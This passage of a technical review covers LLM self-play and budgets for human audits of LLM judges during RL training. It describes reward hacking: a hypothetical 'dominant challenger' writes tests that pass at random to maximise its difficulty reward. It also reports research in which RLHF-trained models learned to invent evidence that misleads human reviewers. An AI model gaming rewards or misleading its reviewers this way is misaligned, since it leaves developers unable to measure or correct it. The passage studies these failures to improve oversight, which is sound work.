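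This effect is hard to observe in *R-Zero* because the proposer is told to write maths problems from the start. The same is true of most of the field. In a survey of self-play studies, *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) found that they were concentrated in domains where a program can check the answers. The paper argues that proposers tend to generate clean, familiar tasks rather than rarer ones, such as those that depend on a subtle metaphor, but the survey shows only what researchers chose to study.

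Two results from open-ended self-play come closer to answering this question, but they suggest different effects of filtering. The pass rate in *Explorer-Zero* may have risen because proposals drifted toward whatever the filter accepts. Kwan and colleagues' proposer drifted toward generic tasks when they removed its filter, so a filter can also prevent drift. A direct test would be to label proposals by type in every round, before and after filtering, and check whether the mix changes.

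### R-Zero's plateau and its labels

*R-Zero* raised Qwen3-4B-Base by 6.5 points on maths benchmarks and 7.5 on general reasoning. But when Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran the method for longer in *R-Diverse*, its performance typically levelled off or declined after three rounds.

One possible cause is errors in the answer key. Wei, Ding and colleagues warn in *Learning What to Practice* (2026) that majority-vote labels for difficult or unclear questions are unreliable, and that training on them can reinforce errors from round to round. Their method therefore drops questions whose two most common answers have similar vote shares, because a new set of samples could produce a different label.

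*R-Zero*'s reward adds to this risk because it favours questions on which the solver's answers are split, where a majority vote is least reliable. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), however, reports that self-made labels became more accurate from round to round on a fixed set of outside questions.

But the gains from that method faded too. When Yu and colleagues ran it, the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, and further rounds added little or lowered it. They suggest this happened because errors in the labels had accumulated.

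### The same problem in different words

One question is to find how many chickens and rabbits are on a farm with 20 heads and 56 legs. Another is to find how many motorcycles and cars are in a car park with 20 drivers and 56 wheels. They share few words, but both reduce to $x+y=20$ and $2x+4y=56$, so a solver that can do one can do the other.

*R-Zero*'s repetition penalty would not detect this because it groups questions by the word sequences they share. It also compares a question only with others in the same batch, so the proposer can return to last round's questions without penalty. Li and colleagues call the result a diversity illusion. The penalty fell during training, which looked like growing variety, but questions increasingly resembled those from earlier rounds, and questions within a round increasingly required the same reasoning.

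To measure that reasoning, they had a 7-billion-parameter coding model turn each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names. A second model converted the programs into vectors, which they then compared. The chicken and motorcycle questions give nearly identical programs. This similarity is direct evidence of repetition, to the extent that one model's programs capture the skill a question needs.

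Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, found that nearly all of the narrowing occurred between the first and second rounds, and that standard measures of word overlap did not detect it. They note that this coincides with the early plateau in the solver's ability that previous work had reported.

In Absolute Zero, where Python supplies the answers, the evidence is less direct. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tracked the entropy of the model's outputs, which fell during training. It fell more slowly when the proposer was left untrained, and it stayed higher in the proposer's role than in the solver's. But a proposer could vary its wording unpredictably and still write the same kind of program every time, so falling entropy only suggests that the tasks are narrowing. The tasks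 were also getting harder, since the solver's success rate on them fell over training.

A solver that becomes too predictable can also stop the proposer from learning. Bailey and colleagues tried updating the solver in their theorem-proving loop by comparing answers within a group, as GRPO does. The solver's entropy collapsed, and it proved each theorem either every time or never. The proposer earns nothing in either case, so it had no signal to learn from, and the long-run result was essentially the same as without self-play.

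### Difficulty that teaches nothing

A proposer rewarded for difficulty can make tasks hard without making them useful. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, work out how far this could go. Their model plays both roles in real code repositories. It plants a bug and writes the tests that define a repair, then tries to fix the bug. If it succeeds in a share $s$ of eight attempts, the bug's author earns $1-1.8s$, or −0.8 when all the attempts succeed or all fail. For a bug that each attempt fixes with probability $p$, the expected reward is

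$$1-1.8p-1.8(1-p)^8,$$

which is highest when $p$ is about a quarter.

The bug's author can reach that rate without writing a real bug. It could write a test that passes at random a quarter of the time, whatever the solver does. Running everything twice would often expose such a test, but the author could base the test's result on the text of the submitted code, so that the same code always gets the same result and the solver still can't predict it. Wei, Sun and colleagues call an author that uses such a strategy a dominant challenger, because its reward no longer depends on how good the solver is.

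They also describe a "tunnel-vision" challenger, which needs less freedom. If long multiplication is hard for the solver, the challenger can keep adding digits. Because the solver never masters every length, the challenger can always set a task of the right difficulty without changing the subject.

Both strategies are theoretical, and the experiments give little sign that the model was close to finding them. Replacing the difficulty reward with one that only checked whether the bug was valid made almost no difference over 150 training steps. Wei, Sun and colleagues think that a success rate from eight attempts is too noisy to teach the model how to control difficulty. The model did, however, mostly make trivial one-line changes when prompted for bugs without further guidance, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0.

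Bailey and colleagues provide the best direct measurement of artificial difficulty. Their proposer began joining statements with "or" only after about 4 million generated proofs and theorems, and the conclusions of its theorems eventually grew to nearly ten times the normal length. They say they saw the problem only because they trained longer than earlier studies had. But Lean checks a convoluted theorem as reliably as a natural one, so this result doesn't show whether proposers move toward checkable tasks.

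### What the remedies achieved

These are the main comparisons. The scores come from different tests, so only the difference within a row is meaningful:

| Remedy | Model and measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of past questions, compared by skill (3 rounds) | Qwen3-4B, seven maths tests | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| The same | Qwen3-8B, seven maths tests | 54.7 | 55.4 |
| Memory of the solver's errors | Qwen3-4B, nine tests | 47.9 | 53.5 |
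| The same | Qwen3-8B, nine tests | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| Blocking 15% of the proposer's vocabulary | Qwen3-4B, six maths tests | 38.3 | 39.3 |
| Blocking 25% of the proposer's vocabulary | Qwen3-8B, six maths tests | 39.4 | 43.8 |
| A guide that scores relevance and clarity | 7B theorem prover, projected share solved | 65.5 | 67.1 |

**Remembering past questions** lets the penalty apply across rounds. Li and colleagues penalise a question for being close to any single earlier question and for being close to the earlier questions on average, using the program-based comparison for both. They also mix old questions into the solver's training, at 30% of the total. After three rounds this beat *R-Zero* by only 0.7 to 1.6 points. The model's continued improvement, to 52.6 and 56.5 after five rounds, is the more useful result. The program-based comparison needs questions that a short program can solve,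 so it wouldn't work for essays or medical advice.

**Remembering errors** lets the proposer target specific weaknesses. Wei, Ding and colleagues have another model compare a failed solution with one that matches the majority answer and record where the reasoning first differs, for example in forgetting to check when an inequality becomes an equality. The proposer then writes questions aimed at the recorded causes, and explores more freely as failures become rarer. If targeted questions and free exploration start out equally common and the failure count halves, free exploration rises to two thirds of the total.

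The gains over *R-Zero* are the largest in the table except for one, but the model that diagnoses the errors is an outside model with its own instruction training. The memory also cannot detect mistakes that the solver makes consistently, because it marks an error as mastered when the solver's answers to related questions agree. If a solver always counted $n=1$ in the perfect-power problem, its answers would always agree, and the memory would direct the proposer away from the question the solver most needed to practise.

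**Blocking random words** is the simplest method. In each batch, Dineen and colleagues barred the proposer from using a random part of the vocabulary, so that it couldn't settle into fixed phrases. The 8B model gained 4.4 points, but about 3.7 of those points come from three small competition sets, and its score on MATH-500 fell by 1.8. There was also more room for improvement, because ordinary self-play had raised that model's score by only 0.5 points in their setup, compared with 5.5 in Li and colleagues' runs. With the 4B model, blocking 25% of the vocabulary lowered the average to 36.5. Two existing methods for preserving entropy gained about 2 points at 8B and nothing reliable at 4B.

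Leaving the proposer untrained also prevents it from drifting, but its tasks then become too easy as the solver improves. In Bailey and colleagues' experiments, a frozen proposer did better than no self-play but worse than a trained proposer, even one without the guide.

A guide kept the proposer's theorems natural but added little to the share of problems solved. Giving the proposer real unsolved theorems to work from helped more. Without either addition, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, but it did substantially better with the unsolved theorems alone. Bailey and colleagues expect that on harder problems the guide itself would have to learn which tasks help.

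Other experiments also support using **fresh outside tasks**. Yu and colleagues had models write 1,000 requests each and calculated the Vendi score, an estimate of how many distinct kinds of request a set contains. Without examples, the two models with the most varied requests scored 12.0 and 11.1. Prompting with a whole dataset of human-written tasks raised the score to 29.1. These scores are for single batches from untrained proposers, so they can't show that the variety would survive training.

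*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) used a small number of human examples to guide the proposer during training. Wei, Ding and colleagues compared this method with *R-Zero*, taking the method's scores from another paper. It averaged 55.1 with Qwen3-8B and 49.9 with Qwen3-4B, about 1 to 2 points above *R-Zero*. For software, the best results came from telling the model to remove large pieces of real code or undo past changes, so that the bugs resembled ones programmers had once fixed.

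**Quotas by task type** address the drift toward checkable tasks most directly, but none of these experiments tested them. With the filter from the invented example, filling a pool of 1,000 tasks, half of them open-ended, would take 5,000 open-ended proposals and 625 others, compared with about 2,200 proposals in total without a quota. If the proposer has already drifted to 11% open-ended tasks, filling the quota from its ordinary output would take about 45,000 proposals. The developer would therefore need to request each type separately and reward the proposer within each type.

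A quota also can't change what the filter accepts. The 10% of open-ended tasks that pass may be the ones most like checkable tasks, such as essay questions whose answers amount to a list of facts. Half the pool would then still be labeled open-ended, but the tasks in that half would keep drifting toward what is easy to check.

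## How should a small number of human reviews be spent?

By reading a sample of self-generated essay tasks, a person could tell whether they were turning into requests for lists of facts. People can also check the answers, but 16 answers to each of 10,000 questions is 160,000 answers, and people can usually read only a few hundred.

Developers can use human reviews to measure how often the judge is wrong, to correct or retrain the judge, or to replace its verdicts on particular answers. Measuring the error rate requires a representative sample of all the answers. Correcting the judge or replacing its verdicts works better when people review the answers it probably got wrong, but the error rate among those answers is a poor estimate of the overall rate.

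### Estimating the true pass rate from 200 reviews

Suppose a judge passes 94% of 10,000 answers, and people review a random sample of 200. They reject 144 answers that the judge passed and accept four that it rejected. If a pass counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, the average difference between the human verdict and the judge's is (4 − 144)/200, or −0.70. The estimated true pass rate is therefore 0.94 − 0.70 = 0.24, or 24%.

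*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) developed the general method. With $G$ for the judge's verdict, $H$ for the human one, $N$ answers in total and $n$ reviews, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{reviewed}} (H_j - G_j).$$

The differences in the example have a standard deviation of 0.50, so the standard error is 0.50/√200, or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 17% to 31%. The judge doesn't need to be accurate, because the random reviews measure its bias and the formula removes it.

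In this case, though, the judge makes the estimate worse. The reviewers accepted 48 of the 200 answers, so their verdicts alone also give 24%, with a standard error of only 3.0 points. The judge accepted 92% of the correct answers and 95% of the wrong ones, so its Youden's index is slightly below zero and its verdicts add noise without adding information.

A better judge would help. If it accepted 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, the standard error would fall to about 2.1 points, and people working without the judge would need about 425 reviews to match that. A later version of the method, PPI++, also multiplies the judge's verdicts by a weight that minimises the error. When the judge has scored far more answers than people have, the share of the variance that it can remove is

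$$\frac{a(1-a)\,J^2}{p(1-p)},$$

where $a$ is the true pass rate and $p$ the judge's. This is 62% for the better judge and 0.3% for the first one. The same index that determines how much a policy can learn from a judge therefore also determines how far the judge can stretch a human audit.

An estimate of the judge's average error can help a developer decide whether to stop the run, return to an earlier checkpoint or change the judge. Subtracting that error from every score doesn't correct the reward, because GRPO's normalisation cancels any constant.

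### Reviewing doubtful answers more often

Random reviews waste effort on answers that the judge nearly always gets right. Developers can review doubtful answers more often without biasing the estimate, provided that every answer has some chance of review and they record what that chance was. In Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, each answer contributes

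$$\Delta = G + (H-G)\,\frac{\xi}{\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is its chance of review and $\xi$ is 1 if a person reviews it and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the average of these contributions. An answer with a 2% chance of review counts 50 times if someone reviews it, standing in for the similar answers that nobody read.

For example, suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 answers are short and 2,000 are long. People review 112 short answers and find that the judge wrongly passed six. They review 88 long ones and find that it wrongly passed 44. The raw error rate is 50/200, or 25%, which is too high because long answers are overrepresented in the sample. Each reviewed short answer represents about 71 answers, and each reviewed long one represents about 23. Weighting the reviews by these numbers gives an error rate of about 14%.

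Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the best probability of reviewing an answer is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that kind of answer. Above a certain level of error, people should review every answer of that kind. If the judge errs on 5% of short answers and 50% of long ones, people should review long answers about 3.2 times as often, which gives the 112 and 88 above. This lowers the standard error to about 2.3 points, from about 2.6 with 200 purely random reviews. Reviewing long answers ten times as often, in direct proportion to the error rate, would raise it back to 2.6.

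They also derive the best rate for random reviews when both kinds of verdict cost money:

$$\pi = \sqrt{\frac{c_G}{c_H}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[(H-G)^2]}{\text{Var}(H)-\mathbb{E}[(H-G)^2]}},$$

where $c_G$ and $c_H$ are the costs of a judge's verdict and a human review. If a review costs 1,000 times as much, people should check about 3% of the answers that the better judge scores. When the judge's mean squared error is close to or above the variance of the human verdicts, the formula no longer applies and the best policy is to use human verdicts alone. The judge that passed 94% is far beyond that point, at 0.74 against 0.18. During training, the judge has to score every answer anyway, so the number of reviews that a developer can afford matters more than the ideal rate.

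In experiments on synthetic and real data, Angelopoulos and colleagues found the largest savings where some examples were much harder than others. But nobody knows where the judge fails until people have reviewed some answers, and a wrong guess can distort the estimate. If an answer with only a 0.1% chance of review is reviewed and turns out to be a wrong pass, it counts 1,000 times and moves the estimate for 10,000 answers by ten percentage points.

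Accepting a little bias can sometimes reduce the total error. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a judge's scores correlate with human ones. It draws 20 random subsets, measures the judge's agreement with other language models on each, and has people label the subset where that agreement is closest to its value on the full set. This lowered the average error by 18.7% compared with a random subset and cut the number of labels needed by 32.5%. The method assumes that agreement between models varies in the same way as agreement with people. This is risky for a trained policy, since Zhou's policy produced wrong answers that judges from several developers accepted.

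### Looking at the results before the reviews are finished

An ordinary 95% confidence interval isn't reliable if a developer checks the estimate after every batch of reviews and stops when it looks good. The interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one planned check, and each further check adds another chance of error. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, however often the developer checks.

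One way to build such a sequence is to bet against each possible pass rate. To test a rate of 50%, the developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1, which grows by half each time a reviewer rejects an answer and shrinks by half each time a reviewer accepts one. If the pass rate is 50%, the bet is fair, and the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Eight rejections in a row would raise it to 25.6, so the developer could discard 50%. The interval at any moment consists of the rates the developer hasn't yet discarded.

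*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines such bets with weighted reviews. The method selects answers for human review at random until it has at least 30 labels. It then uses these labels to estimate where the human verdict is hardest to predict from the judges' scores, and sends more such answers to people. The chance of review depends only on earlier labels and never falls below a set minimum, which keeps the intervals valid even if all the judges are biased.

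The test used Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between pairs of model answers, to estimate how often one judge agreed with people. The method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval ten points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100.

Being free to look at the results at any time makes the interval wider. In simulations with about 2,000 human labels, the final interval was 5.4 points wide, compared with 3.4 points when the same method calculated it only once, at the end. A developer who has already decided on 200 reviews and won't act before they are all in has no reason to accept a wider interval.

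In the simulations, reviewing the answers on which several judges disagreed did markedly worse than random review. Choosing answers on which the judges were undecided did about as well as random review, while the learned rule needed 10.4% fewer labels. Judges can agree and all be wrong, as Zhou's panel often was, and a rule that selects for disagreement rarely sends those answers to a person.

For their anytime-valid interval, Gao and colleagues assume that the answers keep coming from one fixed distribution, but training changes that distribution at every update. For example, pooling equal numbers of wrong answers from the start and end of Zhou's main experiment would give a false-positive rate of 79%, although the rate was 65% at the start and 93% at the end. A developer can instead freeze a checkpoint, generate answers from it, review them until the interval is narrow enough, and start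 a new sequence of reviews for the next checkpoint.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

Human labels can also show what kind of mistake the judge makes. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, model a judge's underlying score as

$$Z^{\text{judge}} = \beta Z^{\text{human}} + \gamma^{\top} X,$$

where $X$ lists features such as length, tone or formatting, and $\gamma$ measures how much the judge over- or undervalues each one relative to people. A small set of human labels is enough to estimate these values. If the judge overvalues length, the developer subtracts the length term from its scores. With six judges and two benchmarks, the corrected scores agreed better with human ratings than the originals did.

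This correction, unlike subtracting a constant, changes which answers in a GRPO group score highest, so it could change what a policy learns. But Maia Polo and colleagues tested it only as an evaluation method. A policy trained on the corrected score could still exploit any judge preference that isn't among the listed features.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which describes a model that writes mathematical proofs, used human labels to train the judge. Experts scored proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions and 0 for fatal flaws. The judge then learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward of one minus the distance between its score and the expert's. It could earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if it invented the flaw, so experts also rated its critiques. A second model learned from those ratings to check whether the reported flaws were real.

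The developers then used the judge's scores to reward the model that writes the proofs. As that model improved, its proofs became harder to judge, and the developers needed new labels. In the last two rounds, they replaced the experts with an automatic procedure that judged each proof many times and checked the reported flaws. The experts therefore did most of their work early, teaching the judge what counts as a flaw. But repeated judging can't reveal a flaw that the judge and the checking model both consistently miss, so proofs from the later rounds still need some human review.

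### Sending selected answers to people

A developer who can't fix the judge can overrule some of its verdicts. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose which ones when the judge has picked the better of two answers. A small network uses a few human-checked verdicts to estimate the probability that people would agree with each of the others. The method then moves uncertain estimates towards those of similar comparisons with more reliable labels, and sends uncertain cases to people for review. The new labels go back into the network, and the cycle repeats until the estimates settle. The developer can then keep the verdicts people would probably agree with and reverse those they would probably reject.

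The network represents each answer with features from an existing reward model. If that model can't distinguish a convincing wrong answer from a right one, the case may look certain and never be sent to a person for review. Reviewing a few of the confident verdicts at random would show how often this happens.

*Hybrid Preferences* (2024) earlier tried to decide which comparisons should get human labels and which could get model labels, using a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after training on a given mixture of the two. The best mixtures produced better reward models than either kind of label alone. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns, so sending people the hardest cases is not always the best use of their time.

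The most detailed training results come from Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*. They trained a reward model on GPT-4o's preferences between pairs of answers, then ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with GPT-4o's labels. Labels at the top were mostly right. At the very bottom, where the reward model scored the other answer much higher, they reversed GPT-4o's labels automatically. People labelled pairs starting just above those. The researchers trained the next reward model on the human labels, repeated to give them more weight, and on the more trustworthy GPT-4o labels.

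In one study, researchers worked on a quarter of the data, obtained human labels for about a quarter of that, and used the final reward model to relabel everything. Human labels covered 6% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless replies, and 7% in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Before the final relabelling, accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF and from 78.8% to 88.0% on TL;DR.

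Replacing 6% of the labels can directly correct at most 6% of them, so most of the first gain must have come from the reward model applying the corrections to similar pairs. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, the full method reached 87.7% accuracy after five rounds. Simply adding the few human labels to the noisy ones, with no extra weight and with the doubtful GPT-4o labels left in the training set, gave only 75.8%, barely above the 75.7% reached without any human labels.

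Xu and colleagues then trained policies with DPO on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their answers with those of the model before DPO. These are the shares of comparisons that the trained policies won:

| Labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o with random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o with targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

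On HH-RLHF, targeting beat random labelling by 5.6 points with the same number of human labels. Its smaller lead over full human labelling might come from the reward model smoothing out inconsistent human choices, as Xu and colleagues suggest, but it could also reflect the preferences of the model that graded the answers. The human labels came from existing datasets, so the experiment didn't test how live reviewers handle a queue of mostly hard cases. The pairs were also fixed, so the policy couldn't produce new kinds of answers that exploit the reward model.

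Before replacing human reviewers entirely for a type of task, a developer can check whether the judge is as good as an ordinary reviewer. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) have at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. They leave out one person at a time and compare how well that person and the judge match the others. The judge passes if it does well enough against at least half of the people, after an allowance for its lower cost. At least one of the six models they tested passed on nine of ten datasets. Because of the allowance, a judge can pass while being slightly worse than a person, and passing on ordinary answers doesn't show that it would pass on answers from a policy trained against it.

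### Spreading the reviews over a run

Only some of these methods have been used in training. *DeepSeekMath-V2* used expert scores to train the judge for a reinforcement learning run. *RLTHF* and *Hybrid Preferences* used human labels to train reward models, and *RLTHF* also trained policies. Published tests cover only evaluation for prediction-powered inference, weighted reviews, confidence sequences, *Metric Match*, *AURA*, score recalibration and the annotator test described here. No study directly compares review schedules during reinforcement learning against a judge, so advice about timing has to rely on what is known about how judges fail.

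Early reviews can correct the judge before the policy learns to exploit its mistakes, but they can't measure mistakes that only appear later. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, for example, reviews at only the start and the end would have shown an improvement and missed the late decline. Xu and colleagues found that labelling in rounds gave up to 4.2 points more accuracy than labelling the same number of pairs at once. They recommend about two batches and found no clear further benefit from smaller ones.

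A few dozen reviews per checkpoint are enough to detect only large changes. With 50 wrong answers from each of two checkpoints, a rise in the false-positive rate from 65% to 93% would be easy to detect. Reliably detecting a rise from 65% to 70% would take about 1,400 wrong answers from each. Finding wrong answers also takes more reviews as the policy improves, because they become rarer and reviewers can't identify them in advance. At 20% accuracy, 63 random reviews contain about 50 wrong answers, but at 90% accuracy it takes 500 reviews to find that many.

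Random reviews are also poor at finding rare exploits. If one answer in 500 contains a phrase that always fools the judge, 200 random reviews will miss it about two times in three. Reviewers can instead target answers that have suddenly become longer, earn unusually high scores or repeat a phrase. Developers could also use easily computed signals, such as the probability gap that Mahmoud and colleagues measured, to decide when to hold an extra round of reviews. A sensible plan is to review a random sample at every chosen checkpoint for measurement and use the remaining reviews to search for exploits.

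The overall average can hide a failure on one type of task. If medical questions make up 5% of the pool, 200 random reviews include only about ten of them, and an error rate near 50% would have a standard error of 16 points. Reviewing 50 medical answers would reduce that to 7 points. The square-root rule would usually assign fewer, because it minimises the error in the overall average and doesn't account for some mistakes, such as a wrong dose, mattering more than others. Developers have to decide separately how precisely they need to know the error rate on dangerous tasks, and then give those reviews less weight when they calculate the overall average.

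### Keeping some reviews out of training

Suppose a judge agrees with people on 140 of 200 reviewed answers, and a developer retrains it on all 200. If it then agrees on 190 of them, it may have improved, or it may have memorised the corrections. The developer needs new reviews to find out which. New reviews are also needed if the labels are used to train the policy or a reward model.

The simplest way to avoid testing a judge on the reviews used to correct it is to divide the questions at random before anyone reviews the answers, with one part for correcting the judge and the other for measuring its accuracy. All the answers to a question should stay in the same part, because 16 answers to the same question often share a mistake, and a judge that has learned from one will look more accurate on the rest than it would on new questions. Near-copies of a question should stay together for the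 same reason.

The same review can be used to measure the judge and to retrain it, if the measurement comes first. The developer records the judge's verdict, gets the human verdict, adds the difference to the estimate for the current judge, and then uses the human verdict for retraining. Gao and colleagues' method follows this order when it learns to predict human labels, since each prediction uses only earlier reviews. The developer then needs new reviews to make an estimate for the retrained judge.

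Choosing a judge prompt by its score on the reviews also makes that score a biased estimate of the prompt's accuracy. If a developer tests 20 prompts on 200 answers each, and every prompt is 80% accurate, the best will appear about 85% accurate by luck, assuming their results vary independently.

### Reviewers can be misled too

All of these methods treat the human verdict as correct, but a policy can learn to produce wrong answers that people accept. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. The rewards approximated human judgement. Reward models trained on human ratings scored the answers about passages, and the two simplest unit tests scored the programs, because people who checked programs mostly wrote simple tests themselves.

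Reviewers then checked answers from before and after training, without knowing which model had written them. They had three minutes for each answer about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and ten minutes for each program. Training raised their approval by 6.0 to 9.4 points on the passages and by 14.3 points on the programs, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers about passages that they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. The share of wrong programs that they accepted rose by 18.3 points.

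The trained models had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for. No one had trained the models to deceive, and the rewards were of a kind commonly used in training. The reviewers earned more for correct verdicts, so they were motivated to judge accurately.

More reviews don't correct for reviewers' mistakes. If 24% of the answers are correct, and reviewers accept 90% of those and 65% of the wrong ones, they will approve 71% of all answers. Increasing the number of reviews from 200 to 2,000 reduces the standard error from about 3 points to about 1, but the estimate stays near 71%. Prediction-powered inference would adjust the judge's estimate towards the same wrong figure, and a judge retrained on these labels would learn the reviewers' mistakes.

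The experiment shows that people can be misled when they have only three minutes, which is too short to read such a passage carefully. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people could answer the questions given enough time. The models were also small by current standards. A more capable policy might write subtler errors that take longer to find, though Wen and colleagues didn't test this.

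A developer may therefore do better with fewer, slower reviews in which people have the source documents, can run the code, and record their own answer before they see the policy's. A developer can also combine quick and slow reviews. Angelopoulos and colleagues define cheap and expensive raters broadly enough that the expensive one can be an expert. People could review 1,000 answers quickly, and specialists could then examine a random 100 of those without a time limit. The average difference between the quick and slow verdicts on those 100 corrects the quick estimate, just as the human reviews corrected the judge. If the policy has become so convincing that the quick reviews carry almost no information, the 100 slow reviews will give a better estimate on their own.

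## What do the different checks cost in a training run?

Having a specialist read an answer without a time limit costs far more than having a language model score it, but the model scores every answer and the specialist reads only a sample. Which costs more in total depends on the size of the run, the length of the answers and the prices.

### A worked budget

Take a run of 500 steps. At each step, the policy writes 8 answers to each of 64 prompts, and the judge scores every answer on 8 criteria. That makes 4,096 judgements a step, or about 2.05 million judgements of 256,000 answers in the whole run. If people also review a share $\rho$ of the answers, the checks cost

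$$C = 256{,}000\,(8\,c_J + \rho\,c_H) + F,$$

where $c_J$ is the price of one judgement, $c_H$ the price of one human review, and $F$ the one-off cost of setup work such as writing reference answers.

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) assumes that a human judgement costs $5 and a model's costs $0.01 or less, but neither figure was measured. At $5 each, reviewing 1% of the answers would cost $12,800, and reviewing all of them would cost $1.28 million. Five dollars buys three minutes from someone paid $100 an hour, and the reviewers in Wen and colleagues' study often accepted wrong answers when they had three minutes. Ten minutes from a specialist paid $150 an hour costs $25, so having specialists review the 1% sample would cost $64,000.

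The one published price for judging in a real training run comes from *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which describes an open-source tool for judging with rubrics. Rao and Callison-Burch used the tool to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 50 steps. Each step had 32 prompts with 8 answers each, and each answer was judged on an average of 7.44 criteria, so the run needed about 95,000 judgements. Gemini 3 Flash made them for roughly $12, or $0.00013 each.

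Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, later gave newer judges the same 5,003 judgements on essays, dialogues and other fairly short texts. One of the judges, Jev, is a *decision model*, which returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation. Dividing each total cost by the number of judgements gives these prices:

| Judge | Texts | Price per judgement | Cost of 2.05 million |
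|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Short texts | $0.000013 | $26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Answers in the training run | $0.00013 | $260 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Short texts | $0.00037 | $750 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Short texts | $0.00083 | $1,700 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Short texts | $0.0029 | $6,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Short texts | $0.0041 | $8,400 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Long research reports | $0.0066 | $13,600 |
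| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Short texts | $0.012 | $25,400 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Long research reports | $0.040 | $81,800 |

Gemini 3 Flash cost about 50 times as much per judgement on research reports as in the training run, at least partly because the reports are long and the judge rereads the whole report for each criterion. The $260 is therefore best treated as a lower bound.

Price is also a poor guide to accuracy. On criteria from HealthBench, Jev matched 77.1% of the human labels. Luna cost 29 times as much as Jev over all the texts and matched 70.4%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cost 325 times as much and matched 79.6%.

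At $5 a review, the 1% human sample costs more than the judge if each judgement costs less than $0.00625. Of the judges in the table that scored short texts, all but Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than that per judgement.

### How long the checks take

Luna took 859 seconds to make its 5,003 judgements, mostly with 16 to 32 requests running at once. At that speed, the worked run would spend nearly 12 minutes per step waiting for rewards, or about four days in total. Sending ten times as many requests at once would cut the total to about ten hours, if the provider allowed it. Jev would need about 24 seconds per step.

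A judge run on the developer's own hardware can delay training by less than its total judging time suggests. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared two judges in otherwise identical GRPO runs. The larger judge used 24.98 hours of judging time and the smaller one 2.33 hours, but the runs took 11.2 and 8.9 hours, because many judgements ran in parallel and the rest of the training took the same time in both. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), however, reports that judge requests took up most of each training step, even though the method spreads them over parallel workers.

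Checking claims against evidence requires searching as well as judging. If each answer makes eight claims, the run needs 256,000 requests to extract them, then has about 2.05 million claims to search for and judge. There appears to be no published price or delay for this part of a training run. If a search costs half a cent, the searches cost about $10,200. If each takes one second and 100 run at once, they add 41 seconds a step, or 5.7 hours over the run. Searching once per prompt and saving the pages, as Chen and colleagues did, needs at most 32,000 searches, which would cost $160 and could finish before training starts.

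Human reviews are slower still. At three minutes each, 2,560 reviews take 128 hours of reading, so people can correct the judge between stages of training but can't supply the reward at each step.

### What each check buys

The model prices below use Luna's price per judgement, although a comparison with a reference may need a longer or shorter prompt than a rubric criterion:

| Check | Running cost | Delay | Errors it can catch | Setup work |
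|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Processor time; no published price | Short, unless the tests run slowly | Wrong final answers, failed tests, wrong format | Known answers, or tests for each task |
| Comparison with a reference | $90 for 256,000 judgements | One request per answer | Answers that conflict with the reference | A trusted answer for each question |
| Rubric | $750 for 2.05 million judgements | Up to eight requests per answer | Missing content and any faults the rubric lists | A rubric for each question |
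| Search | $750 for the verdicts, plus claim extraction and searches | Searches come before the verdicts | Claims that the sources contradict | A search service or a collection of pages |
| People, 1% of answers | $12,800 at $5 each | Hours or days | Faults that no rubric lists, and the judge's own mistakes | Instructions and qualified reviewers |

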